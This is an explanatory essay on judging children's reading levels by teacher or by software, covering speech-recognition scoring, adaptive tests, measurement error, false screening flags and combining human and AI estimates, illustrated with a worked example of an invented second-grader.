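# Should AI Help Decide a Child's Reading Level, or Should Teachers Keep That Judgement?

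## What a reading level is and what depends on it

A reading level is a label or score that places a child's reading on a scale, either against other children's reading or against the difficulty of texts. Primary schools use levels to choose books, form teaching groups and find the children who need extra help. Traditionally, a teacher worked out the level by sitting beside the child, listening and marking mistakes. Software now produces many of these levels. Some programs record a child reading aloud, turn the recording into words with speech recognition, and count the errors. Others show questions on a screen and make each one harder or easier depending on the last answer. Some school systems, including New Mexico's, require a test of this sort, while others restrict such software.

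### The parts of reading

Reading starts with decoding, which means turning printed letters into the sounds of words. With practice, a child decodes quickly and with little effort, and reading aloud becomes fluent. Oral reading fluency is how accurately, quickly and expressively a child reads a text aloud. Researchers call the expressive part prosody, which covers phrasing, pauses, stress and intonation. The purpose of reading is comprehension, or understanding what the text means. The usual account of how these skills connect is that a child who no longer has to work at reading the words has attention left for the meaning. Van der Velde (2026) gives this account in *Making Wrongs Wright*, a doctoral thesis on automating Dutch reading tests.

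Fluency and comprehension go together in most children, but they come apart in enough of them to matter. The best-known model of how this happens is the Simple View of Reading. As the *Annual Research Review* on reading disorders sets it out, comprehension is the product of two abilities, decoding print and understanding spoken language:

reading comprehension = decoding × language comprehension

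For illustration, if decoding and language are each scored from 0 to 1 and multiplied to give reading comprehension, a child with 0.9 for decoding and 0.4 for language scores 0.36. A child with those scores reversed also gets 0.36. Their comprehension is equally weak, but the first child needs work on vocabulary and spoken language, and the second on letters and sounds.

Critics object that the model defines its two components loosely and that the components overlap. Still, some children do decode well but comprehend poorly, as the model predicts. Ricketts, Sperring and Nation (2014), in *Educational attainment in poor comprehenders*, followed two groups of fifteen British children from the age of nine. Both groups averaged 108 on a decoding test where 100 is the norm, but one averaged 82 in comprehension and the other 103. The researchers chose the children for this contrast, so the size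 of the gap reflects that selection. The weaker comprehenders went on to do worse in the national tests at age 11. In British studies, about 8 percent of children have this profile, and teachers can miss the difficulty because these children read aloud accurately.

Reading speed is also an unreliable measure of understanding. In *Oral Reading Fluency Assessment*, Valencia, Smith and colleagues (2010) tested 279 American children in grades 2, 4 and 6 (roughly ages seven, nine and eleven). They compared the usual fluency score, words correct per minute, with separate measures of speed, accuracy, expression and comprehension. One sixth-grader read 175 words in a minute without an error but scored 17 percent on questions about the passage, while another read 185 words correctly and scored 100 percent. Two of the slowest second-graders had similar fluency scores, 44 and 47, but one misread nearly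 20 percent of the words and the other about 6 percent.

Across all of grade 6, words correct per minute accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in scores on a standardised comprehension test. The four separate measures together accounted for 62 percent. Part of that gain is unsurprising because one of the four measured comprehension, but the other three (speed, accuracy and expression) together accounted for 36 percent.

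Good comprehension tests can measure different skills, so a child's diagnosis can depend on which test is used. In *Similar but different* (Colenbrander, 2017), 95 children took two comprehension tests. Depending on the criteria, between 15 and 34 percent of them got different diagnoses from the two tests, partly because one test depended more on decoding.

### The kinds of level

Words correct per minute is the simplest level to produce. The child reads an unfamiliar passage aloud for one minute. An adult marks each word the child misreads, skips, reads out of order or has to be given after a three-second pause, then counts the rest. The count becomes a level only when someone compares it with norms, which are tables of how other children score. Hasbrouck and Tindal (2017), in *An Update to Compiled ORF Norms*, built a widely used set by averaging the tables of three commercial tests, which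 were based on more than 6.6 million scores. In spring the median second-grader reads 100 words correctly in a minute, a child at the 25th percentile reads 72 and a child at the 10th reads 43. In the autumn of the same school year the median is 50, so a child who reads 72 words then is well above it. The level also depends on the edition of the tables, since the spring median for second grade was 89 in the 2006 version.

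A percentile rank shows only how a child compares with other children. *Understanding FAST Grades K-2*, a guide for families from St. Lucie Public Schools in Florida, gives the example of a child at the 37th percentile, who did as well as or better than 37 percent of children in the same grade nationally. A risk flag gives even less detail. The publisher or the school system sets a cut-off score, below which a child may need help, and the report puts the child in a category such as "at risk" or "low risk". A child who misses the cut-off by one word can fall into the same category as a child who misses it by forty.

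Grade equivalents look simpler but mislead more easily. Renaissance, the company behind the Star tests, gives the example of a fifth-grader with a grade equivalent of 7.6. The child scored as well as a typical seventh-grader after the sixth month of the school year, but that does not mean the child can do seventh-grade work. Renaissance caps the reported figure at three grades above the child's own to discourage that interpretation.

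Book levels work differently because the scale describes books. Irene Fountas and Gay Su Pinnell, two American professors of education, sort books from A to Z by ten characteristics of the text, and sell an assessment for finding which letter a child can manage. In the School Library Journal interview *Fountas and Pinnell Say Librarians Should Guide Readers by Interest, Not Level*, they insist that they made the letters for books and never meant them as labels for children. Several teachers who commented on the interview were unconvinced, and one pointed out that a system for matching books to readers would inevitably give readers letters too.

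The Lexile scale measures readers and texts in the same units. A reader's measure can run from below 200L to above 1600L. According to the Oklahoma State Department of Education's *The Lexile® Framework for Reading*, a child at 1000L should understand about 75 percent of a book at 1000L. This forecast concerns only the difficulty of the text. The framework leaves other judgements, such as whether a book suits the child's age, to teachers, parents and publishers.

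One sitting of a test often yields several of these labels, so a parent may get both a percentile and a grade equivalent from the same twenty minutes' work. The additional labels do not make the test more diagnostic. Farrall (2025), in *Assessment of Fluency, Decoding, and Phonological Processing*, observes that neither the Fountas and Pinnell assessment nor Star Reading is meant to explain why a particular child makes errors.

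### How a teacher finds a level by listening

Teachers usually find a child's reading level with a running record. The child reads a short text aloud while the teacher follows on a copy and notes every departure from it in a standard code. Clemson University's *Calculating Running Record Scores* (2016) gives the example of a child who makes 4 errors in 65 words and so reads 61 of them correctly, an accuracy of 94 percent. At 95 percent or more, the text is easy and the child can read it independently. From 90 to 94 percent, it is "instructional", hard enough to learn from with a teacher's help. Below 90 percent, it is too hard. The teacher tries easier or harder books until the child scores in the instructional range.

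One miscounted error can change how a book is classified. If the teacher had heard three errors instead of four, the accuracy would have been 95 percent and the same book would have counted as easy. The cutoffs also vary by place. The Louisiana Department of Education, for example, starts "easy" at 96 percent.

Teachers also count the times a child misreads a word and then corrects it, because this shows the child is checking the words against the sense. A child with six uncorrected errors and two self-corrections has a self-correction rate of 1 in 4, which is a good sign according to Louisiana's handout. Afterwards the teacher asks questions or has the child retell the story. Shanahan (2025), in *Considering Running Records, and No, I Don't Beat My Wife Anymore*, mentions 75 percent comprehension as a common requirement alongside the accuracy band. Shanahan, a literacy researcher and former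 first-grade teacher, trusts the reading itself more when children know the questions are coming, since they then read for meaning instead of racing.

All of this takes the teacher's full attention while the rest of the class carries on. Downey, Rubin and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of Automated Scoring for Children's Oral Reading*, list classroom distractions, unfamiliar accents and uneven training among the reasons why scores vary. In their own study, trained teachers marked children who were reading into a telephone, and in 31 of 285 readings they went on marking for more than three words after the minute was up. (They may not have heard the signal.)

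It also takes time. Assessing a class of 25 takes just over two hours at five minutes a child, which is enough for a few one-minute passages and settling down between them. It takes more than eight hours at twenty minutes a child, which allows for a whole short book and a conversation about it. K-State Libraries' *Running Records*, a textbook chapter for trainee teachers, suggests that in the first years of school a teacher may do a running record with each child every few weeks.

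By the end, the teacher has more information than the sheet of paper records. The teacher also heard the child read last Tuesday, and knows whether the child slept badly, speaks another language at home, or has ever seen a farm, which matters if the passage is about harvests. Shanahan advises teachers to believe what they see from day to day over the first test result. Researchers use "teacher judgement" to mean this kind of estimate, built from daily work, listening and informal checks.

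### The decisions that use a level

The least serious of these decisions is which book a child reads next. Southwark Council, in London, recommends books the child can read with at least 95 percent accuracy for home reading, and books the child can read with 90 to 94 percent accuracy for teaching. If the level is wrong, somebody notices within a few pages and the child picks another book.

There is still disagreement about whether children should learn from books at their level at all. In *The Right Reading Level—or the Right Reading Challenge?* (Baigelman and Shanahan, 2026), Shanahan argues for teaching most children past the beginner stage from harder, grade-level texts. Shanahan still considers a level useful as a rough gauge of how much support a child will need with the harder book. Louise Baigelman, who founded the literacy organisation Storyshares, replies with the example of a class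 of thirty 14-year-olds, about nine of whom are still learning to decode. Baigelman thinks those nine also need texts they can read. The harm a wrong level does therefore depends partly on what the school believes levels are for.

Placing a child in a reading group has a longer effect than choosing a single book. Jordan School District's *Fountas & Pinnell (F&P) Benchmark Assessment, 3rd Edition*, a set of rules for teachers, requires them to use the assessment to place children for instruction at least twice a year and to record levels monthly. A child in the wrong group gets the wrong lessons until someone moves them.

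Decisions about extra help matter even more, because it is scarce and often means leaving the classroom. Hasbrouck and Tindal treat a score below the benchmark as a reason for further, diagnostic testing. But the score may also decide where a child is taught: Reading Rockets, a website for teachers, describes schools using such scores to pull children out of class or send them back. Screening, a short test for every child to find those who may need help, now often covers dyslexia too. NWEA's *MAP Reading Fluency*, a fact sheet for a test that scores children's recorded voices, lists dyslexia screening among the test's uses. A false alarm takes up some of a child's time and causes the family some worry. A child whom the screening misses may wait months for help, since nothing prompts anyone to look again before the next round of tests.

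Levels also reach parents. Fountas and Pinnell want them kept off report cards, but one teacher who commented on their interview said that the letter level was the largest single factor in the reading grade at their school. Changing what a parent or child has concluded from a grade is harder than swapping a book.

### Three roles for software

When a second-grader reads 72 words correctly in a minute in spring, software can score, recommend or decide. It scores if it only produces that number and leaves the teacher to decide what it means, perhaps after playing back the recording. It recommends if it also proposes a group, a book or a referral, which the teacher may accept or change (a change is called an override). The software decides if the proposal takes effect without anyone's approval, as when a reading program unlocks only the books at the child's level. A district's rule can also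 make the decision, as when it sends every child below the cut-off to extra lessons.

Inge Molenaar, a professor at Radboud University, offers a finer scale in a chapter for the OECD (2021). She adapts the car industry's six levels of automation to education, from full teacher control to full control by the technology. The three roles are enough for reading levels, but they describe how a school uses a program, so the same program can score in one school and decide in the next. A program meant only to recommend can also end up deciding, with no change in the rules, if teachers are too busy to check its recommendations or fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

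People who favour software usually argue first that it saves time. NWEA's *MAP Reading Fluency helps educators accurately assess foundational reading skills* reports that an entire class can be screened in about 25 minutes. Supporters also expect a program to apply the same rules to every child and to record details that no teacher could write down by hand, such as the time spent on each word. In a survey of 1,058 educators reported by Klein (2023) in *Measuring Reading Comprehension Is Hard. Can AI and Adaptive Tools Help?*, 44 percent thought adaptive software judged reading levels more accurately than the alternatives, and 18 percent thought it judged them less accurately.

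People who want teachers to keep the judgement reply that a pupil can score low for reasons unrelated to reading. Catherine Snow, a Harvard specialist in children's literacy whom Klein interviewed, mentions pupils who press the wrong button without noticing or lose interest in a dull story. A teacher in the room can see that happen, explain the level to a parent and change it the next morning.

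## How software turns a child's reading into a level

A program that scores reading aloud does roughly what a teacher does with a running record. The hard part is working out what the child said. In this numerical example, Maya, an invented second-grader, has one minute in January to read a story she has never seen.

### From a recording to a risk category

The program needs a clear recording, often from a room where other children are reading aloud too. Amira Learning, the American company whose test New Mexico's schools use, recommends in its *Amira ISIP User Manual* (2025) that teachers seat children at the four points of a compass, facing inwards, so that their microphones point in different directions. It also recommends headphones when more than five children take the test together.

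Speech recognition then turns the recording into words. In one common design, a neural network divides the sound into slices of about a fiftieth of a second and estimates which speech sounds each slice might contain. The program works out which words best fit the whole series of estimates.

One sentence in Maya's story is "Sam ran down the big hill to the pond." She skips "big", reads "hill" as "hall" and says the second "the" twice. The software's transcript is "Sam ran down the hill to the the pond". It correctly leaves out "big" and repeats "the", but it has "hill" where Maya said "hall".

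Next the program lines up the transcript with the printed text. One method is to find the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. A printed word outside that series counts as missing, and a spoken word outside it counts as extra. Where a missing word and an extra word fall side by side, the program counts them as a misreading.

| Printed word | the | big | hill | to | the | pond |
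|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's reading | the | (skipped) | hall | to | the the | pond |
| Software's transcript | the | (nothing) | hill | to | the the | pond |
| Software's label | correct | missing | correct | correct | correct, one extra | correct |
| A careful adult's mark | correct | error | error | correct | correct | correct |

When the minute ends, Maya has reached the 63rd word of the story. A careful adult would mark five errors (two skipped words and three misread ones) and give her a score of 58 words correct per minute. The software detects four of the five errors and gives her 59. The repeated "the" doesn't affect either score, because the scoring rules that Reading Rockets sets out don't count repetition as an error.

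The difference barely changes Maya's place in the norm table. For second grade in winter, Hasbrouck and Tindal put the 10th percentile at 35 words, the 25th at 59 and the median at 84. Maya's 59 is exactly at the 25th percentile, and 58 would be just below it.

The cut-off matters more. Many American schools use DIBELS, a set of short reading tests from the University of Oregon. Under the *DIBELS 8th Edition Benchmark Goals* (2026), a second-grader who reads 0 to 58 words correctly in the middle of the year needs "intensive" support, one who reads 59 to 77 needs "strategic" support, and ordinary teaching should be enough for one who reads 78 or more. The software's mistake over one vowel has moved Maya out of the group that gets the most help. DIBELS also has cut-offs for accuracy, and both the adult's count (92 percent of words correct) and the software's (94 percent) put her in the middle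 band. A school that looked at both scores would have some reason to hesitate.

Finally, the teacher gets a report with Maya's score, her support category and perhaps the passage with four words marked. Amira Learning gives teachers the recording and a transcript, and lets them override the scoring. Within three working days, the company's staff also check tests that the software flags as doubtful. Neither safeguard is likely to help Maya, because the report shows "hill" as correct and nothing marks it as doubtful. To find the error, her teacher would have to do the work the software was supposed to save, listening to the whole minute and checking it against the text.

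### Why a misread word comes back correct

The mistake over "hill" follows from how developers train the best-known speech recognisers, as *ASR In Literacy* (Henkel, Burleigh and colleagues, 2026) explains. Models such as OpenAI's Whisper learn from huge collections of recordings paired with transcripts. Most of those transcripts leave out false starts, "ums" and repeated words, and training penalises the model whenever its output differs from the transcript. The model also learns which words usually follow others, and uses this to fill in unclear sounds. After "Sam ran down the big", "hill" is much more likely than "hall". Both tendencies are useful when someone is dictating a letter, but in a reading test they remove the evidence the teacher needs.

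In *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts*, Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested the speech recognition software Whisper on recordings of 71 Dutch pupils aged 6 to 13. With no special instructions, Whisper's transcripts revealed 31 percent of the children's mistakes, and only 54 percent of the apparent mistakes in the transcripts were real. When the researchers gave Whisper an unrelated text full of deliberate errors as a sample of the style they wanted, the share of mistakes found rose to 65 percent.

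The researchers also tried adding a language model. When they asked it to line up the printed text word by word with the output of two recognisers and correct the alignment, the system found 70 percent of the mistakes. When they asked it simply to write a better transcript, the system found 32 percent.

Word error rate, the usual measure of a recogniser, can hide this problem. It counts the words a recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words the speaker said. In *Prompting Whisper for Improved Verbatim Transcription and End-to-end Miscue Detection*, Smith, Yee and colleagues at Apple (2025) calculated it using recordings of 367 children aged five to nine. They included a dummy method that copied out the printed text whatever the child read, so it could never find a reading mistake. Its error rate was 6.5 percent, lower than the 9.7 percent of the largest Whisper model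 they tried without extra training.

### Children's voices and classroom noise

Children's speech would be harder to recognise than adults' even if the software faithfully transcribed every reading error. A child's shorter vocal tract raises the pitch of the voice and shifts the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026) explains that the sounds therefore don't match the patterns a model learned from adults. Beginning readers also pause in the middle of words, sound them out and start again.

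More recordings of children would help, but they are hard to get. Researchers need parents' consent, and a six-year-old cannot read into a microphone for hours. Henkel and colleagues add that a voice identifies its owner, so recordings are harder to anonymise than written text.

In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech recognisers on two sets of Dutch recordings. The lowest word error rate was about 5.5 percent on the quiet set and 70 percent on the noisy one. Noise was only part of the reason for this gap, because the noisy set also came from beginning readers, who mostly read single words and made many mistakes, and the researchers had trained their best models on recordings from the quiet set.

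The same study also shows how much training on children's speech can help. Among the quiet recordings that off-the-shelf Whisper transcribed as an exact match to the page, one in five contained a reading mistake. Training a medium-sized Whisper model on about eight hours of Dutch children's speech reduced this to about one in sixty. The model still missed some errors. In one published example, a child read *schrapen* (to scrape) as *schrappen* (to delete), but the transcript had *schrapen*.

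On the noisy set, a match with the page was just as reliable, but the trained model produced a match for only a third of the recordings in which children had read correctly. A school could accept the matches and have a teacher listen to the other recordings, but in a noisy classroom the teacher would still have to listen to most of the recordings.

### Checking a known text

A reading test has an advantage over dictation because the program can be given the text in advance. Instead of transcribing freely, it can check whether the child's attempt at each printed word sounds close enough. Amira Learning says its product works this way. *Delivering Equity* (2026), the company's white paper defending the test's fairness, says that Amira "is not ASR" (automatic speech recognition) and calls it a Reading Error Detection system.

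Whether the software accepts a pronunciation as close enough depends on how people labelled its training data. Amira Learning tells its annotators to ignore consistent features of a child's accent, such as a Spanish speaker's "h" sound in place of "j". Under that rule, an annotator should accept "heel" for "hill" from a child who always pronounces the vowel that way, but reject Maya's "hall". The company concedes that some accent features can't be distinguished from reading errors, and that Amira does not completely discount them.

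To set the level, the software uses the grade the school has entered for the child as well as the recording. According to the company, a third-grader listed as a first-grader will get an inaccurate score.

Giving a program the text does not remove its tendency to report the printed word when a child says something else, and may strengthen it. Smith and colleagues trained Whisper to use the page along with the recording. Before training and without the page, their largest model caught 89 percent of the words that children had replaced with other words, but most of the replacements it reported were false alarms. With training and the page, there were far fewer false alarms, but the share of replacements caught fell to 51 percent. Another version put the labels "omit", "substitute" and "insert" into its output. Its most common error was marking a replaced word as correct, as the software did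 with "hill".

Some languages have too little recorded speech to train a recogniser. Smit, Louw and Kamper (2025), in *Towards few-shot isolated word reading assessment*, tried a method for these languages that needs no transcription. An adult records 15 examples of each test word in Afrikaans, and the program measures how closely a child's recording resembles them. In trials with adult speakers, about 95 percent of the judgements were right. With children the figure was about 65 percent, where guessing would give 50. The researchers cut the children's words from recordings of four- and five-year-olds telling stories, so the trial tested the method without measuring anyone's reading. Similar words caused the most trouble. The program could not reliably tell a child's *huis* (house) from *muis* (mouse), which is the kind of mistake a reading test has to catch.

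### KIRA, an openly described design

Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to judge these choices. Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues (2026), a team at the University of California, Berkeley, make this complaint about commercial reading tests, including Amira, in *KIRA*. The paper describes their own system, also called KIRA, which they designed to screen children from kindergarten to second grade.

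KIRA runs two speech recognisers on the same recording of a passage. One produces words, which KIRA lines up with the page as in Maya's example. The other produces phonemes, the separate speech sounds that make up words, and KIRA compares these with the sounds it expects for each printed word. If the second recogniser picks up less than 60 percent of a word's sounds, KIRA leaves that word out of the sound analysis so that a bad patch of recording doesn't count against the child. If it picks up none of them, KIRA treats the word as skipped.

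With Maya, the first recogniser might still produce "hill". The second might detect the vowel of "hall" and tag the word, which would give her teacher a reason to replay that moment. The count of correct words would not change, because it comes from the first recogniser alone.

The teacher sees the passage as a grid of coloured words and can click on a tagged word to compare the expected sounds with the recognised ones. Fixed rules produce this report, so the same recognised words and sounds always give the same result. A school can also send the scored results to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which writes a plain-language summary. The summary might mislead a teacher, but it cannot change the score. KIRA's score for a passage is the number of words read correctly out of the total, so the school would still have to add the timing, the norm table and the cut-off to turn that score into a level.

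For single words, KIRA uses only the sound recogniser. It allows for a child who says "th-th-the" by looking for the cleanest stretch of the recording, and it treats "p" for "b" as a smaller error than "k" for "b", because the mouth makes "p" and "b" in nearly the same way. Scoring single words is ambitious, since Henkel and colleagues rank single words and separate sounds as the hardest reading tasks for today's recognisers, which have little or no context to work from.

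Training on children's speech improved both parts of KIRA. The word error rate fell from 13.88 to 8.84 percent, and the phoneme error rate fell from 41.66 to 23 percent, which is still high. If Maya's 63 words contain about 190 phonemes, a recogniser with that error rate would make about 44 mistakes, far more than Maya made. A teacher would have to listen again before accepting any tag.

The test recordings were also easier in one respect than the intended use. They came from MyST, a public collection whose speakers are aged eight to ten according to *K-Function* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), while KIRA is for children of about five to eight. The Berkeley team also made its phoneme labels for training by converting written transcripts into standard pronunciations, so these labels cannot show how a particular child mispronounced a word. Dong and colleagues have so far tested only the separate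 components. They plan to compare the phoneme results with experts' labels and to try the system in classrooms.

Even perfect recognition would not show whether Maya understood the story.

### How a silent test chooses its questions

Silent tests can ask about meaning directly. Most adaptive ones choose their questions with item response theory, a family of statistical models that place children and questions on one scale. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the child's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

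chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When a child's ability equals a question's difficulty, the child has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73 percent if ability is one unit above difficulty and falls to 27 percent if it is one unit below.

Suppose the program starts by treating three ability levels as equally likely for a child called Maya: −1, 0 and 1. Its first question has a difficulty of 0, and she gets it right. A stronger reader is more likely to do that, so the three probabilities change from a third each to about 18, 33 and 49 percent, and the program's estimate, which is their weighted average, rises from 0 to about 0.3. The next question is a little harder, at 0.3, because a question provides the most information when the child has about an even chance of answering it correctly. Maya gets this one wrong, and the estimate drops to about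 0.04. Real tests use much more closely spaced ability levels and ask many more questions, then convert the final estimate into a scale score, a percentile or a grade equivalent.

The test also needs rules for when to stop. Amira Learning's product, which combines reading aloud with adaptive questions, ends a task when the estimate is precise enough, when time runs out or when the child makes several errors in a row. It can add questions for a child close to the cut-off for dyslexia risk.

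The program receives Maya's choices and perhaps the time each one took. A wrong answer looks the same whether she misread a word, did not know what it meant or touched the wrong part of the screen. With four options, a child who guesses will be right a quarter of the time. Some models allow for guessing in general, but they cannot identify which correct answers were guesses. Maya's teacher also has no recording to check afterwards.

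### Asking a language model for a verdict

A newer approach uses a general language model to score the reading. Li and colleagues tried this with Meta's Llama 3.1 on recordings of Californian children in kindergarten to second grade. For each child, the model received the official scoring guidelines, the printed passage, a phoneme transcript from the team's own recogniser and four examples that people had already scored. From these it produced a single score. The score can vary when the same request is repeated, so the researchers ran each request five times and compared all five results with a trained examiner's score.

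The accuracy of the verdict depended heavily on the transcript. The average error was 14.8 percent with the worst of six transcripts and 8.4 percent with the best. The recordings totalled less than two hours, so this is an early result.

In this arrangement the language model receives only text, without the child's tone of voice. If Maya says "hall" but the transcript shows the sounds of "hill", the model has no way to detect the mismatch. Li and colleagues chose a phoneme transcript for this reason, noting that ordinary recognisers often return "bird" when a child has said "bed".

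Some newer models accept the recording itself. *Rubric-Guided Fine-tuning of SpeechLLMs for Multi-Aspect, Multi-Rater L2 Reading-Speech Assessment* (2026) uses a written rubric to train such models to rate people reading in a second language. *ChildVox* (2026), a collection of tests for audio models, includes tests in which a model rates a child reading one sentence. For fluency, the model must choose among "intermittent or little fluent", "fluent in general" and "fluent". For prosody, the top category requires "native-like intonation and rhythm", which an English learner could lack while reading every word correctly.

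These requests also include an instruction to give the label with no explanation. This makes the answers easy to mark in a benchmark, but a teacher who disagreed with "fluent in general" would have no list of errors to check. Maya's teacher can at least play the recording and count the words.

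## How much error any reading level contains

Maya's teacher can replay the recording to establish that she read 58 words correctly and not 59, but that count covers only one minute with one story. Another story or another morning would have given a different count, whether a teacher or a program did the counting.

### The range around a score

Test theory treats a score as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average the child would get over many tests of the same kind. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between children. The typical size of the error, called the standard error of measurement, follows from it:

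standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Many tests use a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. With a reliability of 0.90, the standard error is 15 × √0.10, or about 4.7 points. Suppose a school gives extra help to children below the 20th percentile, which is 87.4 on this scale. A child with a true score of 90 should not qualify, but has about a 29 percent chance of scoring below the cut-off. A child with a true score of 85 should qualify, but has about a 31 percent chance of scoring above it. A child with a true score of 100 has less than a half percent chance of scoring below the cut-off.

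In *Estimates of the standard error of measurement for curriculum-based measures*, Christ and Silberglitt used 63,207 readings by 8,200 pupils and found a median standard error of 10 words correct per minute, with a range from 5 to 15. *Lower SEM for CORE vs Traditional ORF* (2019) gives 8 to 10 words as a realistic figure, and recommends the standard error to teachers as more useful than a reliability coefficient. In the norm tables for the winter of second grade, the gap between the 25th percentile and the median implies a standard deviation of roughly 37 words, so a standard error of 10 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.93. That reliability is high, but a teacher acting on a single score still has to allow for an error of about 10 words.

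Maya's 59 is such a score. One standard error either way gives a range of 49 to 69, which should contain her true score about two times in three. Two standard errors give a range of 39 to 79, which should contain it about 95 percent of the time. That wider range includes scores in all three DIBELS support categories. The software's mistake on "hall" changed her score by one word.

Progress is even harder to measure because it is the difference between two scores, and both contain error. The standard error of the difference between two one-minute readings is about 14 words. The median second-grader gains 50 words between autumn and spring, or perhaps nine in six weeks, so two readings cannot show whether six weeks of extra lessons helped.

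A teacher's running record has the same problem even if the teacher marks every word correctly. Suppose a child who misreads 6 percent of the words in books of a certain difficulty reads a 65-word passage from one of them. If the errors fall at random, there is a 45 percent chance that the child makes three errors or fewer, which rates the book "easy", a 46 percent chance that it is rated "instructional", and a 9 percent chance that it is rated "too hard".

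Listening to a child read again can reduce the error, but extra passages on the same day can't correct for the child having a bad day. Anderson, Park and colleagues (2012), in *An Examination of Test-Retest, Alternate Form Reliability, and Generalizability Theory Study*, gave American first-graders several versions of short reading tests on two occasions a week apart. In one class of 18, the children had to break spoken words into their sounds, and nearly half of the variation in scores came from individual children doing better on one occasion than on the other. The researchers estimated that giving five versions on the same day would reduce the standard error only from 8.4 sounds to 7.5, while giving one version on each of two days would reduce it to 6.2. In another class of 18, day-to-day changes accounted for only about a tenth of the variation, so the exact figures are uncertain.

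In *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) argue that someone who has to accept or reject candidates should ignore the standard error and take the highest scores. They reason that if two scores counted as equal whenever their ranges overlapped, each score would equal its neighbour, and so every score on the scale would be equal. This is a good argument when a school has ten places and eleven children. But a school can often hear the child read again a few days later, which an admissions office can't do.

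### How many flags are false

Screening studies usually report sensitivity, the share of children with a reading difficulty whom a method flags, and specificity, the share of children without one whom it does not flag. Suppose 20 children in a group of 100 have a difficulty and both rates are 80 percent. The method flags 16 of the 20 and misses four. It also flags 16 of the other 80, so half of its 32 flags are false.

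The proportion of flags that are false depends heavily on how common the difficulty is. If only five of the 100 children have it, the same method produces about 23 flags, of which 19 are false. A publisher can therefore accurately quote the same two rates to two schools, even though a flag is much more likely to be false at one than at the other.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. In the first example, the method classifies 80 of the 100 children correctly, but so would a method that never flagged anyone. To compare a teacher with a program fairly, we need both rates for each, because one may miss fewer children simply by flagging more.

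A second check of the flagged children reduces false flags but increases misses. Suppose a teacher reviews the 32 flagged children, is also right 80 percent of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to the software's. The teacher will confirm about 13 of the 16 real difficulties and only about three of the false ones. Most of the remaining flags are now correct, but the number of children with an undetected difficulty has risen from four to about seven, because the teacher wrongly clears about three and never reviews the four the software missed.

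### How 97 percent agreement hides missed errors

Companies and researchers often report how many words a program and a person mark the same way. Suppose a teacher and a program both mark the same 1,000 words, each marks 50 as errors, and they agree on 970.

| | Program marks an error | Program marks correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher marks an error | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Teacher marks correct | 15 | 935 | 950 |
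| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The teacher and the program agree on 97 percent of the words, but most of those are words that the child read correctly and that hardly anyone would mark wrong. The program misses 15 of the 50 errors the teacher marked, or 30 percent, and the teacher misses the same share of the errors the program marked.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that two scorers would reach by chance:

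kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both scorers marked 5 percent of the words as errors at random, they would both mark an error on 0.05 × 0.05 of the words and both mark correct on 0.95 × 0.95, so they would agree on 90.5 percent of the words. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.68. A program that marked every word correct, like the dummy method that copied out the printed page, would agree with the teacher on 95 percent of the words and have a kappa of 0.

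Kappa treats the two scorers alike, so it can't show which of them is right. To judge that, researchers need a more careful third marking as a standard. *Estimation of Misclassification Rates for Human and AI Reading Accuracy Measurements*, a student poster by Vu from Texas Christian University, uses such a marking to separate two kinds of mistake, rejecting correctly read words and accepting misread ones. A child's recorded score is the number of correctly read words the scorer accepts plus the number of misread words the scorer accepts.

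Maya read 58 words correctly and got five wrong. A scorer who accepts 95 percent of correct words and catches 65 percent of misread ones would give her about 57 on average. One who accepts 99 percent of correct words but catches only 5 percent of misread ones would give her about 62. The first total is nearly right partly because the correct words the scorer rejects and the misread words it accepts cancel out. A program can therefore match the teacher's total but mark the wrong words as errors, which would mislead a teacher who used those marks to plan a phonics lesson.

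### What a second opinion adds

Averaging a teacher's estimate with a program's should reduce the error, since one may be too high where the other is too low. How much it helps depends on r, the correlation between their errors. If the two estimates are equally accurate:

error variance of the average = error variance of one estimate × (1 + r) / 2

If two estimates each have a standard error of 10 words and their errors are unrelated (r = 0), their average has a standard error of 7.1 words. That rises to 8.7 if r is 0.5 and to 9.5 if r is 0.8. At r = 1 it is 10, so the second estimate adds nothing. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler show how quickly the value of consulting further sources falls when their errors are related.

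*Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts' judgements in medicine, and higher ones in economic modelling and sports forecasting. Those figures overstate how much a second opinion loses in value, because experts also agree when they are right, and only shared errors reduce that value. But shared errors are common too. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction when forecasting. Instructing the models to reason differently rarely changed this.

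In reading, r depends on what the teacher bases the judgement on. If the teacher and the program score the same recording, a hard story or a bad night's sleep lowers both scores. Replaying the recording could correct the "hall" mistake but not those errors. A teacher's estimate based on three weeks of lessons shares much less of the program's error, so it is more useful as a second opinion even if it is no more accurate by itself.

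Averaging a teacher's estimate with a program's score reduces error less if the teacher has already seen the score and moved towards it. Suppose the two original estimates have unrelated errors, each with a standard error of 10, and the teacher moves halfway towards the software's score. The teacher's new estimate is the average of the two, with a standard error of 7.1. If the school then averages that estimate with the software's score, the software counts three times as heavily as the teacher's original estimate, and the standard error rises to 7.9. If the teacher instead moves nine-tenths of the way, the teacher's new estimate has a standard error of 9.1, only slightly better than the software's score alone.

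*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Useful information can't harm a decision-maker who weighs it perfectly, but AI help can make decisions worse when a person treats overlapping information as independent. A simple precaution for schools is to have teachers write down their own estimate before they open the report.

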